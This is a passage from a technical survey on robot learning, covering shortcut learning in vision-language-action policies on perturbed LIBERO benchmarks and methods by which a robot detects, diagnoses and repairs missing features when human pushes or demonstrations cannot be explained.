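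To test the explanation, they fine-tuned π0, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, on a real arm. In the fine-tuning data, one camera viewpoint always appeared with one object and its instruction, and a second viewpoint with another object and its instruction. When they swapped the pairings, π0 succeeded 20% of the time and scored 0.6 on a scale of shortcut use, where 1 is the worst. Adding demonstrations of a third object from both viewpoints raised success to 75% and lowered the shortcut score to 0, so a shared task can work in practice despite the loophole in the example. Generating images of each scene from the other viewpoint raised success from 20% to 55%.

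More variety can also strengthen the spurious correlation. In a simulated version of the experiment, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint. For MiniVLA, a smaller model, success on new pairings of task and viewpoint dropped to zero.

### Perturbing a standard benchmark

Most tests of these policies use LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which an arm moves household objects. The standard test tasks differ from the training tasks only by very small changes to the objects' starting positions. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changed the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task and the surroundings. OpenVLA, π0 and its successor π0.5 had all scored above 90% on the standard tasks, but they nearly always failed when the positions or the task changed. The best result the paper highlights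 under position changes was 38%, for π0.5 on one group of tasks. In individual trials, policies reached for a bottle of salad dressing that was no longer there, and carried out the usual movement when the instruction was a string of random letters.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models on seven kinds of change. The table gives success rates for some of them, in per cent:

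| Model | Unchanged | Camera viewpoint | Arm's starting pose | Instruction wording | Background | Object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 92.4 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 92.5 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 78.5 | 70.4 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 67.7 | 70.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 80.0 | 34.3 |

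A drop in this table may have a cause other than a spurious correlation. For example, a new camera angle changes where everything appears in the image, so a policy may fail because it can't infer the geometry. A small drop doesn't prove that a feature is harmless either, since the new backgrounds in LIBERO-Plus weren't associated with any other task. By contrast, Gerigk and colleagues trained π0 to move a cube left in front of a brown background and right in front of a white one. When they swapped the backgrounds, π0 followed the background instead of the instruction every time.

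Rewording the instructions may also have only a modest effect because the model makes little use of them. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to fetch the original object.

OpenVLA-OFT does not always ignore the instruction. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including OpenVLA-OFT, on 22 kinds of disturbance. Adding distracting content to the instruction cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate to 0.4% of its normal level, so the words clearly affected its actions, though not in the way the user intended. Across all the disturbances, the seven models' success rates fell from 79–97% to 40–63%. Extra objects in the scene did the least damage, and blocking part of the camera's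 view did the most.

### Following the scene or the instruction

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six VLAs on five LIBERO tasks and recorded where the gripper first closed, because a success rate doesn't show what a policy did when it failed.

In the first test, the requested object was swapped with another while the instruction stayed the same. Five of the six models almost always went to where the requested object had been in training. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same, but it reached the moved object in 42 of 200 runs.

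When the scene stayed the same but the instruction requested a different object, OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA went to the location of the scene's original task, so they were following the scene. The two versions of π0, and usually π0.5, went to the place where the requested object had been in its own training scenes. These models used the instruction as a cue for a memorised location.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the cause inside π0.5. The instruction can influence the model's movements by two routes. Through the first, the image features take in the object's name and pass on the object's location. Through the second, the part of the network that generates actions reads the instruction directly. The researchers blocked each route in turn. Under a stricter count, the unmodified model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 runs. Blocking the image route reduced this to 0, and blocking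 the direct route raised it to 64. With the objects in their usual places, the model reached the right one in 199 of 200 runs without the direct route, so training had put little pressure on the model to use one route rather than the other.

Their remedy requires no further training. At each step, it computes how much each route changes the predicted movement, then adds five times the effect of the image route and subtracts the effect of the direct route. This raised success from 16.6% to 40.8% on one group of tasks with moved objects, but lowered it from 96.7% to 95.2% on the unchanged benchmark. The researchers chose the multipliers partly using situations that also appear in the tests. Strengthening the whole instruction instead didn't help overall, and for one object it sent the arm to the memorised location more often.

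### Diversity, augmentation and newer models

More varied training data can greatly reduce these failures. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 successful trajectories with varied conditions. Its success rate under new camera viewpoints rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, and its overall score on LIBERO-Plus rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. But its success rate with new starting poses for the arm rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

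Training on varied images of the same movements can be enough to make a robot policy robust to viewpoint changes. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), training on scenes re-rendered from other angles raised the success rate under camera changes from 16.8% to 79.8%, and an additional training objective raised it to 87.2%. Performance from the normal viewpoint did not decline.

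Several newer models do well on LIBERO-Plus even without training on its variations. The highest overall score in Fei's original comparison, before the extra training, was 69.6%. Since then, *StellaVLA* (2026) has reported 85.1%, *ZimaBlue* (2026) 86.7% and the *iFLYTEK-Embodied-Omni Technical Report* (2026) 89.6%. The iFLYTEK model reached 84.8% with new viewpoints and 91.2% with new layouts, so neither weakness is inevitable. But the model in *ΔWAM* (2026) scored 87.8% overall and only 60.9% with new viewpoints and 58.4% with new layouts.

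Comparisons between these scores need care. *Flex-π* (2026) reports that the released LIBERO-Plus code added details of the perturbation to the instruction in the six categories where the instruction should have stayed the same. Some of the effects attributed to viewpoint or background may therefore come from altered wording.

A model can also score well while relying on a shortcut. In Zhang's tests, π0.5 succeeded 85.8% of the time with the new layouts in LIBERO-Plus, but only 31.7% of the time with the position changes in LIBERO-PRO. In another test, it reached every object moved by less than 20 cm, but only 24% of those moved by more than 30 cm. When Zhang and colleagues gave it other feasible instructions in familiar scenes, using a benchmark from *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026), it succeeded 12.3% of the time. The newer models' LIBERO-Plus scores are good evidence that they withstand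 the changes in that benchmark, but they don't rule out that the models memorised object locations.

Shortcut learning depends on the model as well as the data. Gerigk and colleagues fine-tuned several VLAs on the same two LIBERO tasks, each filmed from its own viewpoint, and then swapped the viewpoints. π0 followed the viewpoint in 99% of runs and π0.5 in 100%, while the much smaller SmolVLA never did. Replacing SmolVLA's vision-language model generally made it more prone to the shortcut. But even the original SmolVLA completed the task in only 10% of the swapped runs, so avoiding the shortcut wasn't enough to succeed. SmolVLA also doesn't avoid shortcuts in every setting, since it followed the scene in Zhang's tests.

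Gerigk's remedy, task scrubbing, trains a classifier to guess the task from the image features, while adjusting those features to make the classifier fail. This makes the image a less stable guide to the task, so the instruction becomes more useful. Task scrubbing raised π0's success with swapped viewpoints from 0% to 48%, and π0 stopped using the viewpoint to choose the task. For π0.5, the method worked in two of three training runs, and average success on the original pairings fell from 66% to 45%. On a real robot, where both the cup's colour and the background had predicted the task, one SmolVLA variant went from 0% to 100% success on new pairings. All these experiments involved only two tasks at a time.

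*LangForce* (2026) instead changes the training objective to contrast predictions made with the instruction against those made from the image alone. It reports improvements on three simulated benchmarks and two real pick-and-place tasks.

### Behaviour and internal features

Perturbation tests show how a policy's actions change with its input, but different internal features can produce the same behaviour. Both π0 and π0.5 usually returned to an object's old location. In π0.5, the features for the object's name were linked to its current location, but in π0 they weren't. This difference mattered in practice, because blocking the direct route helped only π0.5. The link also varied between objects within π0.5. For the barbecue sauce, the model's features didn't reliably identify which object the name referred to, and Zhang's remedy didn't help.

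The correlations learned from a collection as large as OXE are even harder to identify. Xing and colleagues showed that policies trained on OXE use shortcuts, but could not show which features they rely on. Their controlled experiments avoid this problem by creating a known correlation, but it may not be the one that matters most in the full dataset.

A robot can behave well even when an irrelevant feature remains in its feature set. After task scrubbing, Gerigk and colleagues trained new classifiers on the image features, and these could still identify the task, although the cue had less influence on the robot's actions. Measuring how much the network attends to each input doesn't reliably show which input controls its actions. When the researchers penalised attention to the image, the instruction appeared to dominate by their internal measure, yet π0 still followed the viewpoint in 68%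 of the swapped runs.

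## Detecting guidance that the feature set cannot explain

Researchers exposed the shortcuts in the previous section by changing one aspect of a scene at a time, which works only if someone already suspects that aspect. A robot in a kitchen has nobody to run such tests, so it needs a warning sign it can compute from the guidance itself.

In 2018, Bobu and colleagues proposed a method for detecting when a robot's features cannot explain a person's pushes, and they extended it to demonstrations in 2020. Designers usually fix β, the parameter for how reliably a person picks good options, but in this method the robot estimates β together with the feature weights. Bobu and colleagues call this estimate of β the robot's situational confidence. If the person's choices look almost random under every weighting, the feature set probably lacks something the person cares about.

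### Estimating β together with the weights

The robot keeps a probability for every combination of weights θ and reliability β, and updates it with Bayes' rule:

new belief(θ, β) ∝ P(guidance | θ, β) × old belief(θ, β).

An earlier example had three routes with values of (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) on the robot's two features, and only the middle route avoided the person's elbow. Suppose the weights can't be negative, and the robot starts out considering values of 0.1, 1 and 3 for β equally likely. If all the weight is on one feature, the Boltzmann model predicts:

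| β | Person takes the middle route | Person takes the third route |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 33% | 37% |
| 1 | 24% | 67% |
| 3 | 5% | 95% |

Five demonstrations of the third route raise the probability that β is 3 from 33% to 85%, while five demonstrations of the middle route raise the probability that β is 0.1 to 82%. Dividing the weight between the two features makes 0.1 even more probable. No weighting makes the middle route the best, so a person who keeps choosing it seems to be choosing at random.

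This comparison works only because Bobu and colleagues fix the length of the weight vector at one. Otherwise, weights of (30, 0) with β = 0.1 would fit the demonstrations of the third route exactly as well as (1, 0) with β = 3, and a low β would no longer indicate a poor fit.

Low confidence also limits what the robot learns about the weights. When β is zero, every weighting predicts the same random behaviour, so the guidance provides no evidence for one over another. A robot that averages over β will therefore barely update its belief about the weights when its features can't explain a demonstration.

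For a task with three features, the researchers used 19 weight vectors and nine values of β between 0.01 and 100. The robot can raise an alarm when the most probable β is below a threshold for every weight vector. No threshold value is universal, so they suggest setting it with a few simulated demonstrations. In one simulation, the demonstrated path was perfect for keeping the cup away from the person's body, but the robot had no feature for that distance. Its belief spread almost evenly over the weight vectors and settled on the lowest values of β.

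### Demonstrations with known and missing features

Bobu and colleagues then asked 12 people to guide a real seven-jointed arm, holding a cup of coffee, from a cupboard shelf past a laptop to just above a table. The robot always had the movement, table and laptop features, but the researchers varied the instructions they gave people.

When the task was to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations made the robot highly confident in the correct weights. The most probable β was 100 for one particularly good demonstration, but only about 1 for all 12 together, because two people came too close to the laptop. Even so, the combined demonstrations made the robot more certain of the correct weights.

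When people kept the cup away from their own body, confidence was low under every weighting, and it was lower still with all 12 demonstrations. More evidence therefore strengthened the conclusion that none of the robot's weightings fitted, whereas in the earlier example with a fixed β it increased the probability the robot assigned to a wrong weight.

The method did less well when the researchers changed the starting position. Some people's paths now kept away from the laptop as well as from their body, and from one of these demonstrations the robot concluded with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. Other people took a short path close to the laptop, which led to low confidence. All the demonstrations together also gave low confidence, though it was slightly higher for the laptop than for the other features.

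Keeping the cup close to the table was also difficult, although the robot had a feature for it. That feature adds up the distance to the table along the whole path, so the best path drops to the table immediately and stays there, but most people lowered the cup gradually. The robot could not clearly infer the weights from a single demonstration, but from all 12 together it inferred the right weights with a reasonably high β.

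### Measuring wasted effort in a push

Considering every combination of weights and β takes too long when the robot has to respond while a person is pushing it. Bobu and colleagues therefore estimate β for pushes without using the weights. They assume the person decides how the features should change, then chooses an easy push that changes them that way. If an easier push would have had the same effect on the robot's features, the person was probably trying to change something else.

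The robot estimates β in five steps:

1. **Measure the effect.** The robot bends its planned path in the direction of the push u, as in the usual method, and computes the feature totals Φ(u) of the bent path. The effort is ‖u‖², the sum of the squared torques on the joints.
2. **Remove the weights.** The full model makes the probability of a push proportional to exp(β(θ·Φ(u) − λ‖u‖²)), where λ is the cost of effort. Among pushes that lead to the same feature totals, θ·Φ(u) is constant and cancels out. What remains is exp(−βλ‖u‖²).
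3. **Find the smallest equivalent push.** The robot searches for the push u\* with the least effort that satisfies Φ(u\*) = Φ(u).
4. **Approximate the probability.** To get a probability, the robot has to divide by a total over all the alternative pushes. Bobu and colleagues include every possible push in this total, but heavily penalise those that lead to other feature totals. They then treat the result as a bell curve centred on u\*. Its width in each direction is proportional to 1/√β, which gives

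   P(u | β) ≈ constant × β^(k/2) × exp(−βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)),

   where k is the number of dimensions of the push, 7 for an arm with seven joints.
5. **Choose the best β.** The logarithm of this expression is (k/2)·ln β − βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²), plus a constant. Its derivative with respect to β is k/(2β) − λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²), and setting this to zero gives

   β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)).

For example, let k be 7 and λ be 1, and suppose the robot's feature set includes height and the person's push has a squared effort of 10. If the person pushes almost straight down, the smallest push that lowers the cup by the same amount might have a squared effort of 9.5, so the estimate is 7 / (2 × 0.5) = 7. If the person is mainly turning the cup upright and lowers it in the process, the smallest equivalent push might have a squared effort of 2, so the estimate is 7 / (2 × 8), or about 0.44.

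The formula has no finite value for a perfectly efficient push, because the difference in effort is zero. A prior that makes extremely high values of β improbable avoids this, and Bobu and colleagues note that such a prior is often appropriate. The estimate also depends on how hard the person pushes. If the features change in proportion to the push, pushing twice as hard in the same direction raises the efforts from 10 and 9.5 to 40 and 38, and the estimate falls from 7 to 1.75 even though the person aimed just as well.

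### Scaling the weight update

The robot next converts its estimate of β into a probability that its features explain the push. To find which estimates are typical of explained and unexplained pushes, the researchers recorded examples of both and fitted a chi-squared distribution to each group. If an estimate of 0.44 is nine times as common among unexplained pushes as among explained ones, and the robot starts with even odds, the probability that its features explain this push is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%.

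The weight update is the usual one multiplied by a factor p between 0 and 1:

θ_new = θ_old + α·p·(Φ(intended) − Φ(original)).

When p is 1, the robot learns from the push as usual, and when p is 0, it does not change the weights. In an earlier example, a person lowered a tilted cup slightly while turning it upright, which changed the robot's height weight from −0.5 to −0.7. With p = 0.1, the weight changes only to −0.52. The robot still learns nothing about tilt, but it makes a much smaller mistake about height.

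The factor p also depends on how the features changed. If q is the probability based on β and ΔΦ is the change in the feature totals, then

p = q·exp(θ_new·ΔΦ) / (q·exp(θ_new·ΔΦ) + (1 − q)·N(ΔΦ)),

where N is a bell curve for accidental changes, centred on zero. Because θ_new appears on both sides of the update, the robot has to solve for it numerically. The designer also has to choose the width of N carefully. If it is far too wide or far too narrow, N(ΔΦ) approaches zero, p approaches 1, and the robot learns from every push.

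### Experiments with real pushes

Bobu and colleagues asked another 12 people to correct the arm's distance from the table, its distance from the person or the angle of the cup. Each person pushed only once per run, and the robot didn't learn from the push. The researchers could then calculate what β would have been if the robot had known only some of the features, so one recorded push could serve as an example of both explained and unexplained guidance.

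The estimates were significantly higher for explained pushes (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). They varied widely for explained pushes and were close to zero for unexplained ones. The F statistic implies a partial eta squared of 9.91 / (9.91 + 521), or about 2% of the variance, which is a small effect by that measure. A low estimate from a single push can therefore be ambiguous. The experiment also confirmed that unexplained pushes noticeably change the values of the features in a robot's feature set.

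They then tested the full method in a user study with 12 people. In two tasks the arm carried a cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Each person taught the robot with a fixed β and with an estimated β, without knowing how either method worked. The researchers showed participants the desired path beforehand, so everyone had the same goal. In the tasks with a missing feature, they also asked participants to correct any other unwanted changes.

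They measured regret as the difference in feature totals between the robot's path and the desired one. They also measured the total distance the weights moved during learning, since a large distance suggests that the weights were moving back and forth.

| Measure | Relevant feature missing | Relevant feature known |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | Lower with estimated β (p = 0.001) | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) |
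| Distance travelled by the weights | Shorter with estimated β (p = 0.0025) | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) |

In a survey, people reported less unintended learning with the estimated β (p = 0.0046), saying, for example, that they had to undo fewer corrections. (The paper's reported F of 9.15, with 1 and 7 degrees of freedom, would give a p-value of about 0.02, which is still below 0.05.) Their ratings of how well the robot had completed the task (p = 0.348) and understood what they wanted (p = 0.46) did not differ significantly. This is unsurprising, because a robot that ignores a push meant to correct the cup's tilt avoids learning the wrong thing about height but still carries the cup at an angle.

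The study is good evidence that the method reduces unintended learning, but its test was easier than a real household because the researchers had calibrated the method on pushes that changed the cup's height and angle, the same two features they later removed. In a home, the missing feature may be one that nobody thought of during calibration. The lack of a significant difference in the tasks with known features also doesn't prove that estimating β has no drawback there, particularly with only 12 people.

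### Correlated features can hide the fault

If a known feature varies with the missing one, it can absorb the missing feature's weight, as the omitted-variable formula showed, and make the guidance look well explained. In the earlier example with the laptop in front of the person, the person cared only about distance to their body but chose the path further from the laptop 70% of the time. A laptop weight of 1 with β = 0.85 predicts the same 70%. The fit therefore gives no sign of a missing feature, and more choices from the same room will only make the robot more confident in the laptop weight.

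Guidance given with the laptop on the opposite side of the table would expose the mistake. The person can also move the objects instead of the arm, as in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026). The robot's movement stays the same, so only the moved objects can explain the feedback.

### Noise can look like a missing feature

The opposite mistake is to treat a clumsy push as a sign that a feature is missing. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a flaw in the Boltzmann model of human choice. Even a researcher can find it hard to tell noise from a missing feature, as with the people who lowered the cup gradually. The robot knew the table feature, so their demonstrations count as noisy, but if they wanted a smooth descent for its own sake, the robot was arguably missing a feature.

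Bobu and Peng mention two ways to separate the causes. One is to collect more data so that random errors average out, but a robot that has to respond to a push in real time has only a few observations. The other, which they consider more promising, is to use better models of human error. They cite one from *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* by Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues (2021).

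That model distinguishes blind spots, which are features a person or robot can't observe, from random errors in carrying out an action. It can do so because a blind spot causes errors only where the hidden feature matters, whereas random errors can occur anywhere. In one experiment, a simulated agent had to collect green objects and avoid red ones, but it couldn't see colour and assumed every object was green. It also acted at random 10% of the time. After 100 observations, the model gave a 70% probability to the correct explanation, that the agent could see an object's position but not its colour.

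The model was much worse at estimating the noise and assigned the highest probability to a rate of 40%. Estimating the noise was still useful. When the agent acted at random 30% of the time and the researchers fixed the assumed rate at 1%, the model attributed random errors to additional blind spots. A household robot that overestimates people's precision could likewise wrongly infer that it is missing features.

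Ramakrishnan and colleagues also tested the model on people cooking from memory in a kitchen where salt and sugar looked the same. The method assumes that the observer knows all the relevant features, the best action in every situation and which of the observed actions were errors. It is therefore suited to finding someone else's blind spots, but a robot with a missing feature can't use it directly to find its own, because the robot lacks the complete feature set to compare with.

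### Rich feature sets explain almost anything

Giving the robot more features makes it less likely that one is missing, but also makes a missing one harder to detect. Suppose the robot has seven features, each responding to the seven joint torques independently of the others. Then only the person's actual push produces the observed changes in all seven features. That push is therefore also the smallest equivalent push, so β is infinite whatever the person meant.

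Bobu and colleagues avoid this by estimating β separately for each feature, because people often change several by accident. But separate estimates are too low when a person deliberately corrects two known features. If a push has a squared effort of 10, with 5 going to each feature, either feature alone leaves half of the effort unexplained. The estimate is 7 / (2 × 5) = 0.7 for both, although the two features together explain the push completely.

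For any single demonstration, a rich set of possible rewards will usually include one that fits it. The robot can detect the fault only when no reward fits all the demonstrations together. In the example with three routes, suppose the weights can now be negative. A demonstration of the first route fits a weight vector of (−1, 0) well, and a demonstration of the third fits (1, 0) well, so either one alone leads to high confidence. If the same person gives both, neither vector fits the pair. A β of 0.1 then makes the pair about 50 times as probable as a β of 3, whichever of the two vectors the robot uses.

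Bobu and colleagues call this a fundamental problem with detecting missing features in expressive models, and say such models need many varied examples. Their experiments used only a few features and simple movements. They didn't test the method on a large neural network, which has far too many weights for the 19-vector approach.

### Disagreement among networks

For neural networks, researchers often use an ensemble instead. They train several networks on the same data from different random starting weights and compare their predictions. If the networks disagree, the robot may be in a situation unlike those in its training data, which Bobu and Peng treat as a possible sign of a misaligned representation.

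*On complementing end-to-end human behavior predictors with planning* (Sun, Jia and Dragan, 2021) tested this idea by predicting the movements of other cars. Five networks with the same design each predicted the next 30 time steps of a car's path. If their predicted endpoints differed too much, the system switched to a simpler predictor based on features such as avoiding collisions, making progress and keeping to the lane. In one experiment, the training data contained only cars leaving a roundabout by one exit, while the test included all the exits.

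The researchers compared disagreement with three other ways of deciding when to switch. The first was a network trained to distinguish the recent movements of cars in the training data from artificial ones, so that it could flag unfamiliar situations. The second was a classifier trained to recognise poor predictions. The third, like situational confidence, checked whether the predictor had given the driver's actual movements a low probability.

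| When the system switches to the simpler predictor | Correct decisions, training exit | Correct decisions, all exits | Average error, all exits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | – | – | 2.96 m |
| Always | – | – | 0.80 m |
| When the five networks disagree | 82% | 83% | 1.27 m |
| When recent movements look unlike the training data | 75% | 85% | 0.91 m |
| When the classifier predicts a large error | 85% | 85% | 0.68 m |
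| After checking 5 steps of actual driving | 68% | 89% | 0.82 m |
| After checking 30 steps of actual driving | 100% | 100% | 0.62 m |

Using disagreement was much better than never switching, but worse than always using the simpler predictor. Sun and colleagues found that the networks often agreed on a wrong prediction. Checking the driver's movements was perfectly accurate after 30 steps, but by then the predicted movement was over. After 5 steps, it detected many of the failures at the new exits but made more mistakes than the other methods in familiar conditions.

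Sun and colleagues report that the ensemble result was very sensitive to how they measured disagreement, and they suggest trying other ways of making the networks differ. Their experiment also concerned unfamiliar roads, not missing features. If the arm's sensors don't record the cup's tilt, five networks trained on the sensors' readings all lack that information and can agree on a wrong explanation.

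### What the robot can do when its confidence is low

According to Bobu and Peng, the robot can ignore the guidance, learn from it in proportion to its confidence, or stop and ask for help.

A robot that ignores the guidance lets the person move it, then carries on with its original task. Bobu and colleagues suggest this for assistive robots that receive occasional corrections. It prevents unintended learning, but it doesn't change the behavior the person objected to. If the person pushed the robot to keep hot coffee away from someone's elbow, the robot will bring the coffee near the elbow again next time.

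In the user study, the robot learned in proportion to its confidence. This is safer than an all-or-nothing decision when the robot can't tell whether its features explain a push, but it only slows unintended learning. With p = 0.1, each push that turns the cup upright changes the height weight by −0.02 instead of −0.2. Because the cup stays tilted, the person may keep pushing, and ten such pushes change the weight as much as one push with ordinary learning.

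A robot can also use its confidence when planning. Bobu and colleagues propose multiplying the reward for each possible weighting by its β before averaging, so that the robot prioritizes the parts of the task it understands best. For future work, they suggest switching to a more expressive set of rewards when confidence is low under every weighting, although this would require more data and computing time.

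Of the three main responses, only stopping to ask can lead the robot to acquire the missing feature, but false alarms make the questions annoying. Suppose 10% of pushes concern a missing feature, and the robot raises an alarm for 80% of these and for 20% of the rest. Of every 100 pushes, 8 lead to justified alarms and 18 to false ones, so only 31% of the robot's interruptions are justified. If it waits for two alarms about the same aspect of the task, and the errors are independent, this rises to 64%. But people may repeat the same clumsy movement, which makes the errors dependent, and waiting then helps less.

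How the robot asks for more demonstrations also matters. Merker and colleagues studied a related problem, in which the robot has the right feature but the demonstrations give too little information about it. They compared three kinds of request, using a real robot arm carrying a mug. The robot gave no guidance, showed the path it would currently take, or named the feature it was unsure about, such as distance to the laptop. Each of the 12 participants tried all three.

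Naming the feature improved the learned reward by 0.021 on average, on a scale where 1 is the full range of rewards among the test trajectories. The reward got slightly worse with no guidance (−0.018) and after showing the path (−0.016). Much of the benefit came from the robot giving more weight to what the new demonstrations showed about the feature it had named. Without this adjustment, the reward got worse even when the robot named the feature (−0.017). When all three methods used the adjustment, their results no longer differed significantly.

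People didn't find the robot that named a feature significantly less work to teach. Five preferred it, five preferred seeing the robot's path, and two preferred no guidance. Some who liked seeing the path said it gave them a concrete movement to correct.

The robot in this study always named the right feature because the researchers had chosen it in advance. A robot without a tilt feature can't ask about tilt. It can say that it doesn't understand a push and show its planned path, but the person has to work out which feature is missing.

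## Diagnosing the fault and teaching or repairing a feature

When a robot's features can't explain a push, the feature the person has in mind may be missing, or it may be present but give wrong values in the current setting. Suppose the robot learned its laptop feature while the laptop was in the middle of the table, and the laptop is now by the window. The feature may still be high in the middle of the table and zero by the window. If the person pushes the cup away from the laptop, the push doesn't change the feature's value, and the robot's confidence is as low as if it had no laptop feature.

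### Why adding a feature every time causes trouble

In *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues (2023) argue that if a robot treated every unexplained push as evidence of a missing feature and asked the person to teach a new one, its feature set would grow without limit and make spurious correlations more likely.

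Suppose the laptop has stood in five places, and the robot has learned a separate feature for each. The robot now carries the coffee around four empty patches of table as well as the laptop. If the person pushes the arm back over one of these patches, the robot lowers the weight for that patch. When the laptop returns there, the robot will carry coffee over the laptop. Where two patches overlap, a single push changes both weights, and the robot can't tell which feature the push was meant to correct.

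### Testing whether an old feature explains the push

Lourenço's method checks the old features before asking for a new one. The robot knows where every object stood in training and where it stands now, but it doesn't know which object each feature depends on. When it receives a push that its features can't explain, it proceeds as follows:

1. Calculate how far the object has moved since training.
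2. Take the planned path and the path as corrected by the push, and shift both back by that amount. They now pass the object's old position just as the real paths pass its new one.
3. For each feature, find the smallest push that would have changed its total on the shifted path by the same amount. Compare the effort of that push with the effort of the actual push, using the same confidence formula as before.
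4. If confidence is high for a feature, conclude that the feature belongs to the moved object, and move the feature with it. If confidence is low for every feature, conclude that one is missing, and ask the person to teach it.

After a repair, the robot returns to the original push and uses it to update the weight of the repaired feature.

Lourenço and colleagues demonstrated this on a simulated seven-jointed arm with a laptop feature and a vase feature. They moved the laptop but left the vase where it was. A person then used a cursor to push the arm away from the laptop's new position. On the real paths, both feature totals were 0 before and after the push. On the shifted paths, the laptop total fell from 20.13 to 18.6, while the vase total stayed at 0. (The laptop feature is higher near the laptop, so the fall means that the push moved the cup away.)

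The fall is only about 8%, but the diagnosis depends on how efficiently the push produced it. Suppose the push had a squared effort of 10, with the same constants as in the earlier examples. The vase feature didn't change, so the smallest equivalent push is no push, and the estimate of β is 7 / (2 × 10) = 0.35. For the laptop feature, the smallest equivalent push is the actual push, so confidence is as high as the formula allows. The robot concluded that the laptop feature should move with the laptop.

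The robot computes the moved feature by looking up values of the old one. Suppose the laptop has moved 40 cm to the right, and the cup is 10 cm to the right of the laptop. The robot takes the point 40 cm to the left of the cup and uses the old feature's value there. The feature's inputs include the positions of the arm's joints, and the base of the arm can't shift, so the robot also calculates a pose for the rest of the arm that would put its hand at that point.

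The robot can apply the same test to new objects. If a phone appears on the table, the robot can check whether the laptop feature would explain a push away from the phone. If it does, the robot copies the feature instead of moving it, and can use later pushes to check the match.

### Limits of the diagnosis

This demonstration covers one simulated case, and it doesn't show how often the diagnosis would be right. It also assumes that each correction concerns one feature. A push that deliberately corrects two features can again look unexplained, and the robot may then ask for a new feature it doesn't need.

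The robot must also know which objects have moved. If it doesn't, Lourenço and colleagues suggest that it try each possible displacement until one explains the push. More attempts would give an unrelated feature more chances to fit by accident. Even with the right displacement, the match can be misleading if the laptop happened to be beside what the person was actually protecting.

Lourenço and colleagues leave to future work the features that the robot learned wrongly from too little data. If the laptop hasn't moved, the displacement is zero, so the shifted paths are identical to the real ones. The test therefore gives the same low confidence as before, and the robot would wrongly diagnose a missing feature.

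### How a person gives feature traces

If a feature really is missing, the person has to supply it. Rating thousands of arm positions would be too much work, and people are unreliable at giving exact numbers. Demonstrations are easier to give, but a good demonstration keeps the arm away from the laptop, so it shows little about how the feature changes near the laptop.

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (FERL) introduced feature traces to solve this problem. The person only has to move the arm from where the feature is strongest to where it is absent. To teach the laptop feature, they start with the cup directly above the laptop and move it outwards until they are comfortable with the distance. They repeat this in several directions and from several heights, because repeating the same trace would teach the robot little more than doing it once.

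Other features need different movements. To teach the angle of the cup, the person starts with it upside down and turns it upright. To teach personal space, they start with the robot's arm in front of someone and move it away. They move it further to the front than to the sides, because people mind an arm in front of them more than one beside them.

Some features have no convenient path from their highest value to their lowest. One example in the study penalises the arm for being above either of two objects and, less strongly, for passing between them. For such features, the person can give rough values for the start and end of a trace.

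### From traces to a feature

A neural network learns the feature from two kinds of constraint. The feature's value should never increase along a trace, and all traces should start at the same high value and end at the same low value.

Ordering the values correctly within each trace would not be enough. One trace could fall from 0.9 to 0.5 and another from 0.4 to 0.1. Both have the right order, but the network assigns 0.9 and 0.4 to two positions that are both above the same laptop.

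Let φ(s) be the network's value for state s, and let P(s ≻ s′) be the probability that s has a higher value than s′. This probability follows the Bradley–Terry model, with feature values in place of rewards. The network minimises

loss = −Σ log P(s ≻ s′) − ½ Σ [log P(s ≻ s′) + log P(s′ ≻ s)].

The first sum covers every pair of states within a trace, with the earlier state as s. The second covers pairs of starting points and pairs of endpoints.

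Suppose the network gives two states values of 1 and 0. If they come from the same trace, the pair adds 0.31 to the loss when the higher value comes first and 1.31 when the lower value does. If both states are starting points, the pair adds 0.81, which the network can reduce to 0.69 by making the values equal. Because the model is probabilistic, a person can wobble a little during a trace without making the data contradictory.

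A few traces produce a large dataset. Ten traces of 31 states each contain 10 × (31 × 30 / 2) = 4,650 ordered pairs, although the 30 comparisons between neighbouring states in each trace imply all the others. The same traces provide only 90 pairs of starting points or endpoints. To stop the ordered pairs from dominating, the researchers copied each pair of starting points or endpoints five times and multiplied its loss by 10, which gives the 90 pairs in this example a total weight of 4,500.

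After training, the robot rescales the feature to a standard range and adds it to the set with a weight of zero. It then updates the weights using the push it couldn't explain, and plans a new path.

### How good the learned features were

An expert who knew the method recorded traces for six features on a real seven-jointed arm. The researchers compared each learned feature with the intended one at 10,000 positions across the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace. With enough traces, the errors were far below those of an untrained network (F(1,113) = 372.0, p < 0.0001). According to *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, a longer version of the study, four traces were enough for the table and laptop features. The feature for two objects was harder to learn, and the network learned only its general shape.

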